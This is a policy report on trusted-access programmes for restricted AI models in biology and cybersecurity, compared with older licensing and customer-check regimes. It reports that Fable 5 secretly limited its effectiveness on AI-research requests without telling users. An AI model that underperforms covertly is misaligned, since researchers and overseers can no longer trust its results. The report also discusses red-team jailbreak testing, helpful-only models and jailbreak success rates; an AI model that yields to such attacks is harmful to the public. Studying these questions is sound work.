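The result is even weaker evidence about approved biologists. A novice may fail because of shaky pipetting or contaminated cells, which written advice can only partly fix. A professional already has those skills and would ask other questions, such as why an experiment failed or which of 50 designs to try first. A model could therefore be very useful to professionals, the people trusted access is meant for, even if it barely helps novices. That would make a wrong approval more dangerous than the trial might suggest.

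The models have also changed since the 2025 trial. Anthropic judged in August 2026 that Fable 5, a model from a year later, could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and give a malicious user significant help that they couldn't find elsewhere. Anthropic based this judgement on its own capability assessments, which may overstate what people achieve in a laboratory, as the trial showed high test scores can.

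The trial also did not compare strict safeguards with relaxed ones. A developer could do that by randomly assigning approved biologists to one or the other and giving them difficult but harmless work. If relaxed safeguards barely helped, there would be little reason to accept the extra risk.

### Why people who test models need fewer safeguards

Researchers who study the models themselves have a different reason to ask for access. If a model refuses to explain how to culture a virus, a tester can't tell whether it lacks the knowledge or is withholding it. The difference matters because a jailbreak can only expose knowledge the model already has. Testers therefore ask for "helpful-only" models, which developers have trained to follow instructions without refusing.

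Other researchers test the safeguards by attacking them. The developer's monitoring cannot distinguish a researcher looking for a universal jailbreak from a criminal doing the same, so honest testers risk losing their accounts. Testers also learn more if they can see which part of the system stopped them, as the UK AI Security Institute could when it tested GPT-5.6.

In return, developers mostly ask for confidentiality. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI said that outside assessors sign non-disclosure agreements and that it checks what they publish for confidential information and factual accuracy. It offers to pay them, but never makes payment depend on the results. When METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published its assessment of GPT-5, it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. METR had seen sensitive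 internal information, and it noted that its other published reports hadn't needed such approval.

The terms can be stricter for biology. OpenAI's 2025 bounty for its ChatGPT agent offered $25,000 to the first person who found a universal jailbreak that made the agent answer ten biology questions. OpenAI chose the participants, and a non-disclosure agreement covered their prompts, the model's answers, and their findings and communications with the company. Anthropic runs bounty programmes through the security company HackerOne, including for flaws in its classifiers, and has a public form for reporting security vulnerabilities.

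Some secrecy is justified, because a successful biology jailbreak produces the text that the safeguards exist to stop. But without publishing any prompts, a tester could report that three people had broken the filter within two days and that the developer took a month to repair it. Customers and governments would learn a good deal from such a report, and it would be of little use to attackers. A confidentiality agreement that covers every finding keeps these facts secret along with the prompts.

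### When the developer controls its critics

The exchange makes testers accountable in much the same way as security professionals. The developer knows who they are, can see what they extract and gets time to fix flaws before anyone else learns of them. In return, testers see evidence that the public doesn't. SecureBio, for example, reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's chemical and biological risk assessment, along with 110 pages of further material.

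Unlike penetration testers, who usually report on someone else's system, model testers may discover something that embarrasses the developer that approved them, and their reports can delay its next product. The developer chooses the testers, decides what they see and can decline to invite them back. Even if it never suppresses a report, a small organization that depends on early access may soften its own wording.

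A developer's safeguards can also distort researchers' measurements. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, the model's safety documentation disclosed that it would limit its effectiveness on requests aimed at developing frontier language models, without notifying the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic (Fortune, 2026). Researchers who study how well models can do AI research would probably have been affected more often than other users, and they might have reported a deliberately weakened result as the model's true ability.

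After an outcry, Anthropic apologized for making "the wrong tradeoff" and made the limit visible. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, welcomed the change but argued that Anthropic should drop this category of refusals. Making the limit visible solves the measurement problem, since researchers can exclude answers that carry a warning, but it doesn't give them access to the work that Anthropic limits.

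### The case for a safe harbour

A safe harbour is a promise not to punish people who follow certain rules. Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed two for AI in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). They argued that developers' terms of service discourage honest testing, because researchers fear a lawsuit or a closed account. They considered developers' own access programmes an inadequate replacement, since a company can favour researchers it likes.

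Under the proposed legal safe harbour, a developer would promise not to sue people who test in good faith and follow its rules for disclosing flaws. The technical safe harbour would protect researchers' accounts, either by having independent bodies such as universities vet researchers beforehand or by letting researchers appeal a suspension to an independent reviewer. Technical protection is probably more useful in practice, because a developer can close an account in seconds, while a lawsuit takes effort.

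Existing protection for researchers is patchy in the United States. The Justice Department's policy on good-faith security research applies only to federal prosecutors, so it doesn't stop a company from suing a researcher or closing their account. In January 2026, HackerOne published a standard promise to protect good-faith AI research, but it helps only researchers who study the systems of companies that choose to adopt it.

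OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are among the signatories of the European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). For models that could cause the most serious harm, signatories agree to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards. They also agree not to retaliate, legally or technically, against these evaluators for testing or publishing. In return, the evaluators must meet conditions such as not deliberately endangering public safety and following the company's disclosure procedure. That procedure can't delay publication for more than 30 business days, unless publishing would materially increase the risk.

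That deadline is much better than an open-ended right of approval, but the company still chooses the evaluators, using criteria it writes and publishes itself. The exception for risk is necessary in biology, though a developer could stretch it to cover a report that is merely embarrassing.

The main objection to any safe harbour is that criminals could call themselves researchers. Strong protection for anyone who claims good faith would weaken the identity checks that trusted access depends on. For most subjects, a developer can handle this by judging conduct, such as whether the person reported the flaw promptly and attacked nobody. In biology, judging conduct afterwards is too late, because a tester who has extracted a dangerous protocol can keep it even after reporting the flaw. Biology testers should therefore be vetted before they start, preferably by a body that the developer doesn't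 control. The promise against retaliation should cover publishing their conclusions but not the protocol.

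## What older licensing and customer-check systems show

Trusted access to AI models is too new for anyone to have measured whether it reduces misuse. Pharmacies, software companies, banks and laboratories have checked and logged their users for much longer, and researchers have measured some of the effects.

### Cold medicine and the pharmacy logbook

Pseudoephedrine is a decongestant that illegal laboratories turn into methamphetamine. Since 2006, US federal law has required shops to keep it behind the counter, check each buyer's ID and record the sale in a log that the buyer signs. One person may buy at most 3.6 grams a day and 9 grams a month.

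At first the restrictions on pseudoephedrine sales seemed to work. *Drug Control* (2013), a report by the US federal auditor, the Government Accountability Office, shows that meth lab incidents fell from more than 24,000 in 2004, when states began restricting sales, to about 7,000 in 2007. By 2010 the number had risen to over 15,000. Officials blamed a simpler production method that needed less pseudoephedrine, and "smurfing", in which a group of people each buy the legal amount and pool it. A box that cost $7 or less could resell for $30 to $100, and recruiters signed up students, elderly people and homeless people as buyers.

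A pharmacist with a paper log can't see what a customer bought elsewhere, so many states adopted an electronic system that links pharmacies and stops any sale over the limit. In 2011 it recorded about 15.5 million purchases in 11 states and blocked about 435,000. Yet in the three states that had tracked sales longest, lab incidents kept rising between 2008 and 2011, from 442 to 1,758 in Kentucky, from 194 to 1,006 in Oklahoma and from 834 to 2,326 in Tennessee.

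The system limited how much could be bought under each name, so buyers used false IDs to buy under more names. Police in Tennessee found that a ring of at least eight people had used more than 70 false IDs to buy 664 grams over nine months. The system had blocked one purchase. Eight people buying up to the federal limit under their own names could have bought 648 grams in that time, so the false IDs seem to have added little to the total. They were probably more useful for keeping any one name from appearing every month.

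The log still helped the police. Officers in Tennessee put a watch on one suspect, received an email when the suspect next bought pseudoephedrine, and found that the drug had gone to a meth cook in Mississippi. But automatic blocking made some investigations harder. Under the older systems in Indiana and Tennessee, anyone who bought too much had committed an offence, which gave police a name and grounds for a search warrant. After the new system began blocking those sales, the offence no longer took place and police often had no lead.

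An AI developer should refuse suspicious requests and keep a record of who made them, rather than copy the older systems by answering to see what happens next. A working exploit can do much more harm than an extra box of cold medicine, and the developer can get most of the benefit of answering from the record alone.

#### Requiring a prescription

Oregon in 2006 and Mississippi in 2010 went further and required a prescription for pseudoephedrine, an ingredient used to make methamphetamine. The best evidence comes from Mississippi, which Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker (2015) compared with a weighted mix of places whose earlier figures resembled the state's. Over the next two years, police seized 766 small methamphetamine labs in Mississippi, 77% fewer than the 3,403 in the comparison group.

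Oregon's results are harder to interpret. GAO's statistical model linked the prescription rule to a fall of more than 90% in the rate of lab incidents. But incidents had already dropped by nearly 63% before the rule, and between 2005 and 2011 they fell by 76% to 94% in neighbouring states without such a rule. An earlier study found that Oregon's rule had no effect, perhaps because so few labs were left.

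Closing meth labs didn't make the drug scarce. Cunningham and colleagues found no effect on its price in Mississippi. Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2014), in *Are supply-side drug control efforts effective?*, estimated that state sales rules cut the number of labs by 36%, but found no change in consumption. Mexican producers replaced the lost supply. According to one estimate, buyers' switch to imports offset 62% to 83% of the price rise the controls would otherwise have caused.

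Honest customers also bore some of the burden. Pseudoephedrine sales and prescriptions in Mississippi fell from about 749,000 units in 2009 to 191,000 in 2011, and nobody knows how many of the people who stopped buying it only wanted to treat a cold. Both states have since returned to selling it without a prescription and tracking the sales. Oregon made the change in January 2022 under Oregon Legislative Assembly's *HB 2648*. Associated Press' *Mississippi law erases prescription for some decongestants* reported that a Mississippi senator pointed to the growth in smuggled meth.

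Controls on large suppliers have a better record. In *Does regulating drug precursors affect illicit drug markets?* (2025), Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray reviewed 26 studies of 37 measures and judged 14 effective. These were 5 of the 10 aimed at wholesale trade, 7 of the 25 aimed at shops, and both cases in which police closed a company that was diverting chemicals. One of those closures, in 1995, halved meth-related hospital admissions in California, though admissions were nearly back to their old level within 18 months. The numbers are small and the measures differed in other ways, but the results suggest that an AI developer would do more good by shutting down one large reseller than by catching the same number of individual buyers one at a time.

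Limits on how much each user can ask for would achieve even less with AI than purchase limits did in pharmacies. A meth cook needs more pseudoephedrine for every batch, so a purchase limit is at least an inconvenience, but an attacker may need to obtain an exploit only once.

### Cobalt Strike and its cracked copies

Cobalt Strike is a program that lets penetration testers control computers inside a network they have broken into, as a real intruder would. Its maker, Fortra, sells it only to customers it has vetted. Criminals got it anyway, mostly by stealing older versions and removing the licence protection. In 2021 attackers used one of these cracked copies against Ireland's health service and took over more than 80% of its IT system, according to Microsoft. Microsoft also estimated that criminals had used cracked copies to try to infect about 1.5 million devices in two years.

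The Conti ransomware gang also obtained a valid licence. Krebs on Security (2022) found from the gang's internal chats, leaked in 2022, that Conti had spent $60,000 to get it. About half seems to have paid for the licence, and the rest went to a legitimate company that secretly bought it for the gang. So Fortra's vetting roughly doubled the price for a group that had at least $180 million in revenue in 2021.

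Conti did worse when it invented a customer. The gang tried to upgrade a free trial in the name of a fictitious firm in Kyiv, and the security company Sophos flagged the account as suspicious, according to its *Countermeasures and observability key to defending against attackers trying to buy security products*. A reviewer can notice that a company has no history, but will find it much harder to notice that a company with a good history is buying for somebody else. The documents that AI developers ask for are also poor at revealing this.

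In 2023, Fortra, Microsoft and Health-ISAC, a group that helps health organizations share information about threats, began a joint campaign against cracked copies of Cobalt Strike. A US court let them seize domains that criminals were using, and they asked hosting companies to take down servers. British police led a related operation that reported 690 internet addresses to service providers in 27 countries. The providers took down 593 of them, according to The Record's *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says*.

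By March 2025, Fortra was seeing 80% fewer unauthorized copies than two years earlier. The partners had seized more than 200 domains. On average, they got newly detected servers taken down in less than a week in the United States and less than two weeks elsewhere.

That is a large effect, but it is Fortra's own count of the copies it could see, and it doesn't show that attacks fell as much. Some criminals may have hidden their servers better or moved to other tools. One alternative, Brute Ratel, was also sold only to vetted testers, but a copy leaked in 2022, which its developer blamed on a disgruntled employee of a customer. Two weeks is also long enough for a ransomware attack.

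AI developers can cut off a customer much more easily than Fortra can, because they can close the customer's account. Cobalt Strike runs on the customer's computer, so a single cracked copy can supply any number of criminals, and Fortra has to hunt for each copy. However, exploits that an AI model has already written may be harder to find than Cobalt Strike, whose servers often have recognizable features that researchers can scan for.

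### NSO Group's government customers

NSO Group, an Israeli company, makes Pegasus, spyware that can read a phone's messages and switch on its microphone. The company sells Pegasus only to governments, under contracts that limit its use to investigating terrorism and serious crime. Israel's defence ministry must approve each export.

NSO's customers have repeatedly used its Pegasus spyware on people other than its intended targets. In a lawsuit, WhatsApp accused NSO of using WhatsApp's servers to deliver Pegasus to more than 1,400 people in 20 countries, including journalists and human-rights defenders, according to Access Now, a digital-rights group. In 2022, Access Now and Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, reported finding traces of Pegasus on the phones of 35 journalists and activists in El Salvador, 22 of whom worked for the news site El Faro.

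NSO has defended itself by saying that its customers choose the targets and that it can't see whom they spy on. It says its contracts oblige them to hand over their logs if it investigates a complaint. In 2021 it reported having cut off five customers for misuse since 2016, losing more than $100 million in revenue. If that is accurate, NSO sometimes enforced its rules. But outsiders had to discover many of the known abuses, because only the customers misusing the product had the full logs. AI customers who hold their own records and review their own alerts would be in much the same position.

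Testimony that became public during WhatsApp's lawsuit also weakened NSO's claim to be a mere supplier. An NSO employee said that a customer only needed to enter a phone number and the system did the rest.

WhatsApp sued NSO Group in 2019. A judge ruled for WhatsApp in late 2024, a jury awarded damages in 2025, and the court permanently barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp's users, according to the Knight Institute's *WhatsApp v. NSO Group* (2026). PureSource News reports that the jury awarded about $444,000 in compensatory damages and $167 million in punitive damages, but the judge cut the punitive damages to $4 million.

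NSO argued that the ban could "force NSO out of business", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *NSO Group appeals order requiring it to stop targeting WhatsApp with Pegasus*. In December 2025 the judge refused to suspend the ban during the appeal. Six months later WhatsApp asked the court to hold NSO in contempt, alleging that the company was still targeting WhatsApp users.

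The penalties therefore came from a lawsuit by a third party that could afford six years in court. They fell on the supplier, while the governments that chose the targets paid nothing. Individual victims have had a harder time. El Faro's journalists sued NSO in California in 2022, but a judge dismissed the case in 2024, ruling that it belonged in another country. An appeals court revived it in 2025.

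OpenAI's ban on offensive operations by government users relies on a similar promise from a similar kind of customer. OpenAI can monitor use of its model more closely than NSO says it could monitor use of Pegasus, and can withdraw access sooner. But to enforce the ban, OpenAI would still have to be willing to confront a government that buys its products and may also regulate it, which a contract can't guarantee.

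### DNA orders and bank accounts

Companies that make DNA to order can check both the sequence and the customer. The US government has published guidance on these checks since 2010, but following it has largely been voluntary. Before then, some companies did very little checking. In 2006 the *Guardian* ordered a short piece of smallpox DNA, which the supplier posted to a home in north London.

Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt ran a much harder test in 2023, with the FBI's approval. They ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers and used simple tricks to disguise them. Suppliers filled 36 of the orders. The test didn't show that an amateur could have made the virus, since assembling it takes considerable skill. But anyone with that skill could probably disguise the orders. The test also provides little evidence of how well the same companies would have caught an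 undisguised order.

Suppliers can improve their screening software. Bruce Wittmann and colleagues showed that toxins redesigned by AI could evade it, and they also worked with suppliers on a patch. The patched tools caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work.

A buyer whom one company refuses can try another. If 38 suppliers each caught 90% of dangerous orders independently, a buyer who tried them all would have a 98% chance of finding at least one that shipped. Suppliers could prevent this by telling each other about refusals, and AI developers could do the same with rejected applicants. A buyer can also split an order into fragments across several companies so that none of them sees the whole order, just as an attacker can split a project between several AI models.

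#### What banks have learned about their customers

Banks have to verify who their customers are, find out who owns any that are companies, and report suspicious transactions. Companies can be the hardest customers to check. For *Global Shell Games* (2014), Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as consultants and sent about 7,400 emails to firms that set up companies, in more than 180 countries. Of the firms that replied, 48% didn't ask for proper identification and 22% asked for none. Banks often start their checks from the documents these firms produce, as does an AI developer that accepts a business registration as evidence.

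Checks also produce many alerts. A survey by the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large US banks, found that 19 of them reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed 640,000 reports of suspicious activity. At a typical bank that kept count, police followed up about 4% of the reports, which means that very roughly one alert in 600 led to a follow-up. The institute wants lighter rules, and the figure misses cases in which investigators searched the reports without contacting the bank. Even so, it suggests that AI developers who investigated every flag from an approved tester might have to review many flags for each one that led to action.

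Anti-money-laundering rules appear to recover little criminal money. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that criminals had laundered about $1.6 trillion in 2009, and that governments seized or froze less than 1% of such money. Ronald Pol calculated in 2020 that complying with the rules cost more than a hundred times the sum recovered. But his comparison leaves out the criminals who never opened an account because they expected to be caught, and the crimes that police solved with bank records. Nobody has a good estimate of either, so the rules may be worth more than the sum recovered.

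Sometimes the main failure is in monitoring transactions rather than checking identities. TD Bank pleaded guilty in 2024 to conspiring to commit money laundering and agreed to pay about $3 billion. It had records of its transactions, but hardly anyone reviewed them, and its automatic monitoring excluded 92% of its US transaction volume for more than six years. One launderer moved over $470 million through the bank and gave its staff gift cards.

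Fines like that give banks a reason to check customers more carefully, but also to drop any who seem risky. In a 2017 survey by the Charity & Security Network, two-thirds of US charities working abroad reported trouble with banks, such as delayed transfers and closed accounts. Small security firms could have similar trouble with AI developers.

### Anthrax and the trusted insider

In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an American with links to white supremacists, bought plague bacteria by mail using the letterhead of a laboratory that didn't exist. Congress responded with a law that regulated transfers of dangerous organisms between laboratories but did little about the people who already worked with them.

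In autumn 2001 someone mailed letters containing anthrax spores to news organizations and two US senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. Congress then required every laboratory that held a "select agent", an organism or toxin on an official list, to register with the government. Anyone with access to one also had to pass an FBI check for disqualifying facts, such as a serious criminal conviction.

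The FBI concluded that the attacker was Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at the US Army's infectious disease institute. Genetic tests linked the spores to a flask he was responsible for, though more than 100 people had access to it. Door records showed that he had spent unusually long hours alone in the laboratory at night shortly before the letters went out. Ivins died by suicide in 2008 as prosecutors were preparing charges, so no court tested the evidence.

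Parts of the case remain disputed. In 2011 the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, found that the scientific evidence alone couldn't establish where the spores came from. The GAO criticized the FBI's genetic testing in 2014, and some of Ivins's colleagues doubt that anyone could have prepared the powder there unnoticed. The FBI had also spent years investigating another scientist, Steven Hatfill, whom it later cleared. The government paid him a settlement worth $5.8 million. The Justice Department has stood by its conclusion about Ivins, but its evidence is circumstantial.

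If the FBI is right that Ivins was the attacker, he was the kind of person that vetting is supposed to approve. He had decades of experience, no disqualifying conviction and a legitimate reason to grow anthrax, and he kept his access to it for years after the new checks began. A panel of psychiatrists and other experts reviewed his medical records and concluded in 2011, with the benefit of hindsight, that the Army should have withheld clearance because of his history of mental illness and threatening behaviour. Since 2013, laboratories that hold the most dangerous agents have had to assess each person's suitability before granting access and keep watching for warning signs afterwards. AI developers have to leave this assessment and monitoring to the user's employer.

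The rules also made research more expensive. Beatrice Dias and colleagues found in 2010 that scientists published more papers on anthrax and Ebola after 2002, but two to five times fewer per dollar of funding. Some of that drop probably came from a sudden increase in funding that laboratories couldn't use well. The United States has had no comparable attack since, but such attacks were also rare before the rules, so this is little evidence that the rules prevented any.

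### Copying, tracing and something to lose

| Record | Could people copy the item? | Could investigators trace misuse? | Did the user have something to lose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudoephedrine | No | Partly, but false IDs and pooled purchases hid the buyers | Often not much |
| Cobalt Strike | Yes, after criminals cracked it | Servers often, the people behind them less often | Licensed firms did, but users of cracked copies had no licence to lose |
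| Pegasus | Not easily | Often to a phone, and sometimes to a likely government | NSO did, its government customers hardly at all |
| Synthetic DNA | Yes, in a laboratory | To the buyer, if the supplier kept records and the name was real | Established laboratories did |
| Bank accounts | No | Often, unless a shell company hid the owner | Established businesses did, hired account holders less so |
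| Select agents | Yes, because living organisms multiply | To a flask, with the rest in dispute | Yes, a career and liberty |

A restricted AI model that stays on the developer's own servers is harder to copy than Cobalt Strike, though users can copy its answers more easily than a box of medicine. Developers can trace misuse to an account, much as pharmacies can trace a purchase to the name on an ID. An established testing firm has a lot to lose, but the company that bought Cobalt Strike for Conti presumably did too, and it either didn't expect to get caught or thought the fee was worth the risk.

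Most of these records show failures better than successes. A journalist can report that a gang obtained a licence, but nobody hears about a gang that decided not to apply because of the requirements. Mississippi is the main exception, because researchers could estimate what would have happened without the rule.

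## What is known about the effects on cyber defence and attack

Nobody appears to have estimated what would have happened without trusted access to AI models, though researchers made this kind of estimate for Mississippi's prescription rule. Developers have instead published counts of the software flaws their models found, and governments have published warnings about attacks.

### From a suspected flaw to a patch

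When a model finds a suspected flaw in software, someone has to confirm that it is real and tell the maintainers, who then have to write a patch. Users are protected only once they install it. The largest published totals are counts of discoveries, and far fewer flaws are known to have been patched.

In June, Anthropic reported that about 50 Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) gives the company's October figures of at least 129,000 verified flaws that partners found between April and July, and another 5,500 from Anthropic's own scans of open-source software. The October figures include less serious flaws, so they aren't comparable with the June figure. More than 33,000 of the flaws were rated high or critical.

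Anthropic based these figures on a survey of only some of its partners and expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. That estimate may be too high, since partners who found many flaws probably had more reason to answer. Outsiders can't easily check it, because companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can fix their own software without disclosing the flaws.

Anthropic's open-source work is easier to follow because the company publishes a dashboard and a ledger of individual findings. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared these with an outside count. The dashboard's figures for November 2 were:

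| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Suspected by the model | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched | 629 |

About 12% of the 5,087 reported flaws had a patch. Some of these flaws may not be real, because Anthropic sends reports to maintainers without reviewing them first if the maintainers ask for that. Reviewers confirmed 94% of the suspected flaws they checked, but they checked only a sixth of all suspected flaws. Anthropic also counts a flaw as confirmed if it is a duplicate or if the maintainers don't want to fix it.

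VulnCheck, a company that sells data about software flaws, is more critical. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes, the number of ledger entries marked as fixed. Cornelißen notes that the dashboard's 629 also includes patches from maintainers who never replied to Anthropic's report. The higher figure is the better measure because a patch protects users whether or not the maintainer replied.

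VulnCheck also attributed 442 entries in the public CVE list to Anthropic, about 0.5% of all those published this year. Attackers had exploited two of them. VulnCheck takes the low number as a sign that the flaws aren't much use to attackers, but it could also mean that defenders patched them in time, which is what Glasswing is for.

The slowest steps in fixing flaws depend on people. Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), estimates that the company had reported 530 serious open-source flaws, of which maintainers had patched 75, and reports that some maintainers had asked it to slow down. Companies can move faster on their own code. The same update reports that Anthropic's business customers had used Claude Opus 4.7, a public model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports even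 more repairs in Anthropic's own systems.

False or exaggerated reports add to the maintainers' work. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the data-transfer program curl, spent hours on five "confirmed" Mythos findings and was left with one low-severity flaw. VulnCheck says that of 34 later reports from Anthropic, the curl project decided that 19 were not security flaws, rated six as low severity and had yet to assess nine. Programmers have examined curl's code for decades, so other projects may have more serious flaws left to find. But VulnCheck also cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of flaws as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

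More careful checking may help get flaws fixed. Cornelißen runs an AI-assisted search, much smaller than Anthropic's, that checks every finding before reporting it. It has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and 80% now have fixes. The two efforts aren't directly comparable, because Anthropic's scans cover hundreds of projects with different maintainers, but Cornelißen's results suggest that fewer, well-documented reports can get a better response.

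In October, Anthropic acknowledged that Glasswing hadn't yet achieved "a sufficient reduction in cyber risk".

OpenAI's results are harder to quantify. In May, OpenAI said early testers had used GPT-5.5-Cyber to validate high-severity flaws, but it gave no number and promised details later. In August, its researchers used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two flaws in Chrome. Google fixed both, which makes this a clearer success, though a small one.

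### What the relaxed safeguards contributed

Even a complete count of patches would overstate the benefit of trusted access, because people would have found some of the flaws without it. Approved users' results may also come from a stronger model, fewer refusals, or both.

The results from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, are mainly evidence about the stronger model. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with the older Claude Opus 4.6. Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time. Anthropic's April launch announcement reports that Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Generations of reviewers had missed the flaw, so the model clearly improved on earlier reviews. But neither example shows how the same model would have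 done with ordinary safeguards.

Anthropic has published one test that does vary the safeguards on a single model. It gave Claude Opus 5.5 the 50 tasks in a cybersecurity test called CyScenarioBench:

| Access | Tasks blocked | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No approval | 50 | 0 |
| Defense Access | 46 | At most 4 |
| Red Team Access | 0 | 34 |
| No safeguards | 0 | 34 |

Red Team Access helped a great deal on these tasks, while Defense Access hardly helped. Daybreak Blue likewise barely helped on OpenAI's test of advanced requests. Both tests covered work that the lower tiers mostly exclude, so they don't measure how much those tiers help someone look for flaws in their own code.

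Approved users may not need relaxed safeguards for much of that work. In May, Anthropic said many public models could already find large numbers of flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones. By October, it said the safeguards on its public models blocked most cyber work, so they might now stop a public model from looking for flaws it could find. It is unclear whether ordinary access would have been enough to find most of the 129,000 flaws or hardly any.

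A developer could separate the effect of relaxed safeguards from that of a better model by giving several versions the same code and computing budget. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a public model finds 60 real flaws, the same model with relaxed safeguards finds 75, and the better, restricted model finds 100. Trusted access would then find 40 more flaws, 15 from relaxed safeguards and 25 from the better model. Crediting trusted access with all 100 would overstate its benefit by a factor of two and a half.

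Some indirect evidence suggests that other people are finding the same flaws as Anthropic. Anthropic had marked about 1,650 findings as duplicates by November, up from two in September. VulnCheck attributes the rise to others finding and fixing flaws while Anthropic's reports waited, though some duplicates could be flaws that Claude reported twice. Anthropic will also give maintainers of open-source and other software 30 days, down from 90, before it publishes a serious flaw (Anthropic, *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines*, 2026). Zorz (2026) explains in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* that AI has made it more likely that someone else will discover the same flaw.

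If another defender would have found a flaw two months later, trusted access brought the discovery forward by only two months. That could still be valuable if the maintainers used the time to write a patch, because an attacker might have found the flaw during those months.

### Attacks in late 2026

Several governments reported more attacks in the autumn. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre had seen AI-assisted attacks rise since September and said good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026).

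Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but the figure counts all reports, whether or not AI was involved, and a single break-in at a shared supplier could produce dozens of reports.

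On December 5 the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, Newsweek reported.

No public report appears to link any of these attacks to an approved user of OpenAI's or Anthropic's schemes. The nearest known cases are Helton's ransomware experiment and the unauthorized use of Mythos in April, and neither is known to have led to an attack. The timing doesn't show whether the schemes contributed either, because although Anthropic opened its three tiers in October, a Chinese developer had released a model with strong hacking skills for anyone to download only weeks before the British agency saw attacks rise.

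As with the lack of publicly known penalties, this could mean that misuse is rare, that developers miss it or that they close accounts quietly. Developers have little reason to announce that they approved a criminal, and victims may never learn which model the attacker used.

Suppose 20 approved users have misused their access, the developer has a 30% chance of detecting each one, and one in ten detected cases becomes public. The chance that no case becomes public would be 54%. With 200 abusers, it would be about 0.2%. On these invented figures, the lack of public cases is strong evidence against hundreds of abusers but very weak evidence against 20. If developers never publish such cases, their absence is not evidence either way.

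Developers could help outsiders judge whether misuse is rare or just undetected by publishing how many accounts they have closed and whether they caught testers secretly hired to pose as abusers. If misuse is rare, they should have closed few accounts and caught the testers. If the testers escaped notice, a low number of closed accounts shows only that detection is weak.

### What attackers can use instead

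An attacker who fails vetting, or doesn't want to give a real name, can download an open-weight model instead. These models were already good at hacking by the summer of 2026 and have improved quickly.

The Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai first ran its own trusted-access scheme, letting only selected security partners use the model while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. After two weeks, Z.ai released the model to everyone.

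Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, could build complete exploits without human help. On ExploitBench it succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but failed against Claude models with safeguards. Vonk (2026) reports in *Open weights, no brakes* that one researcher spent less than an hour over a day supervising GLM-5.3 while it looked for flaws in a popular browser. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer.

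Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which sells a restricted-access competitor to GLM-5.3. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also ranked GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber work. Anthropic had forecast that rivals would take six to twelve months to match Mythos, and the first comparable open model arrived less than three months later.

The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that recent open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

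Moonshot, another Chinese company, tried a different precaution with Kimi K3.1 Pro. It removed material about cyberattacks from the training data, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). That doubled the failure rate, but the score was still far above the previous model's 33%. Much of Kimi's hacking skill therefore seems to come from its general ability to write and understand code, which Moonshot couldn't remove without ruining the model for everyone else. Moonshot published the model's weights on November 4, so criminals can now use it without identifying themselves.

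The availability of such models also limits the extra harm that an approved abuser can do, because that person could have used one too.

There is little public evidence so far of what criminals have done with GLM-5.3. According to the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it by October 6, more than a month after its release (described in Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). But Z.ai can't log what people do with a copy on their own computers, so investigators would struggle to trace an attack to the model. Approved users of a restricted model usually leave a record with the developer or their employer, so the lack of known cases involving them is somewhat more reassuring.

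#### Why the strongest models may still matter

Restricted models are still ahead at some of the most dangerous work. According to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, the restricted model Mythos 5 scored 78.0% on ExploitBench, while GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%. These scores seem to include partial progress, so they are much higher than the share of attempts that produced a complete exploit. On CyberGym, where models reproduce known flaws, GLM-5.3 was slightly ahead, scoring 84.5% to Mythos 5's 83.8%. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer restricted models.

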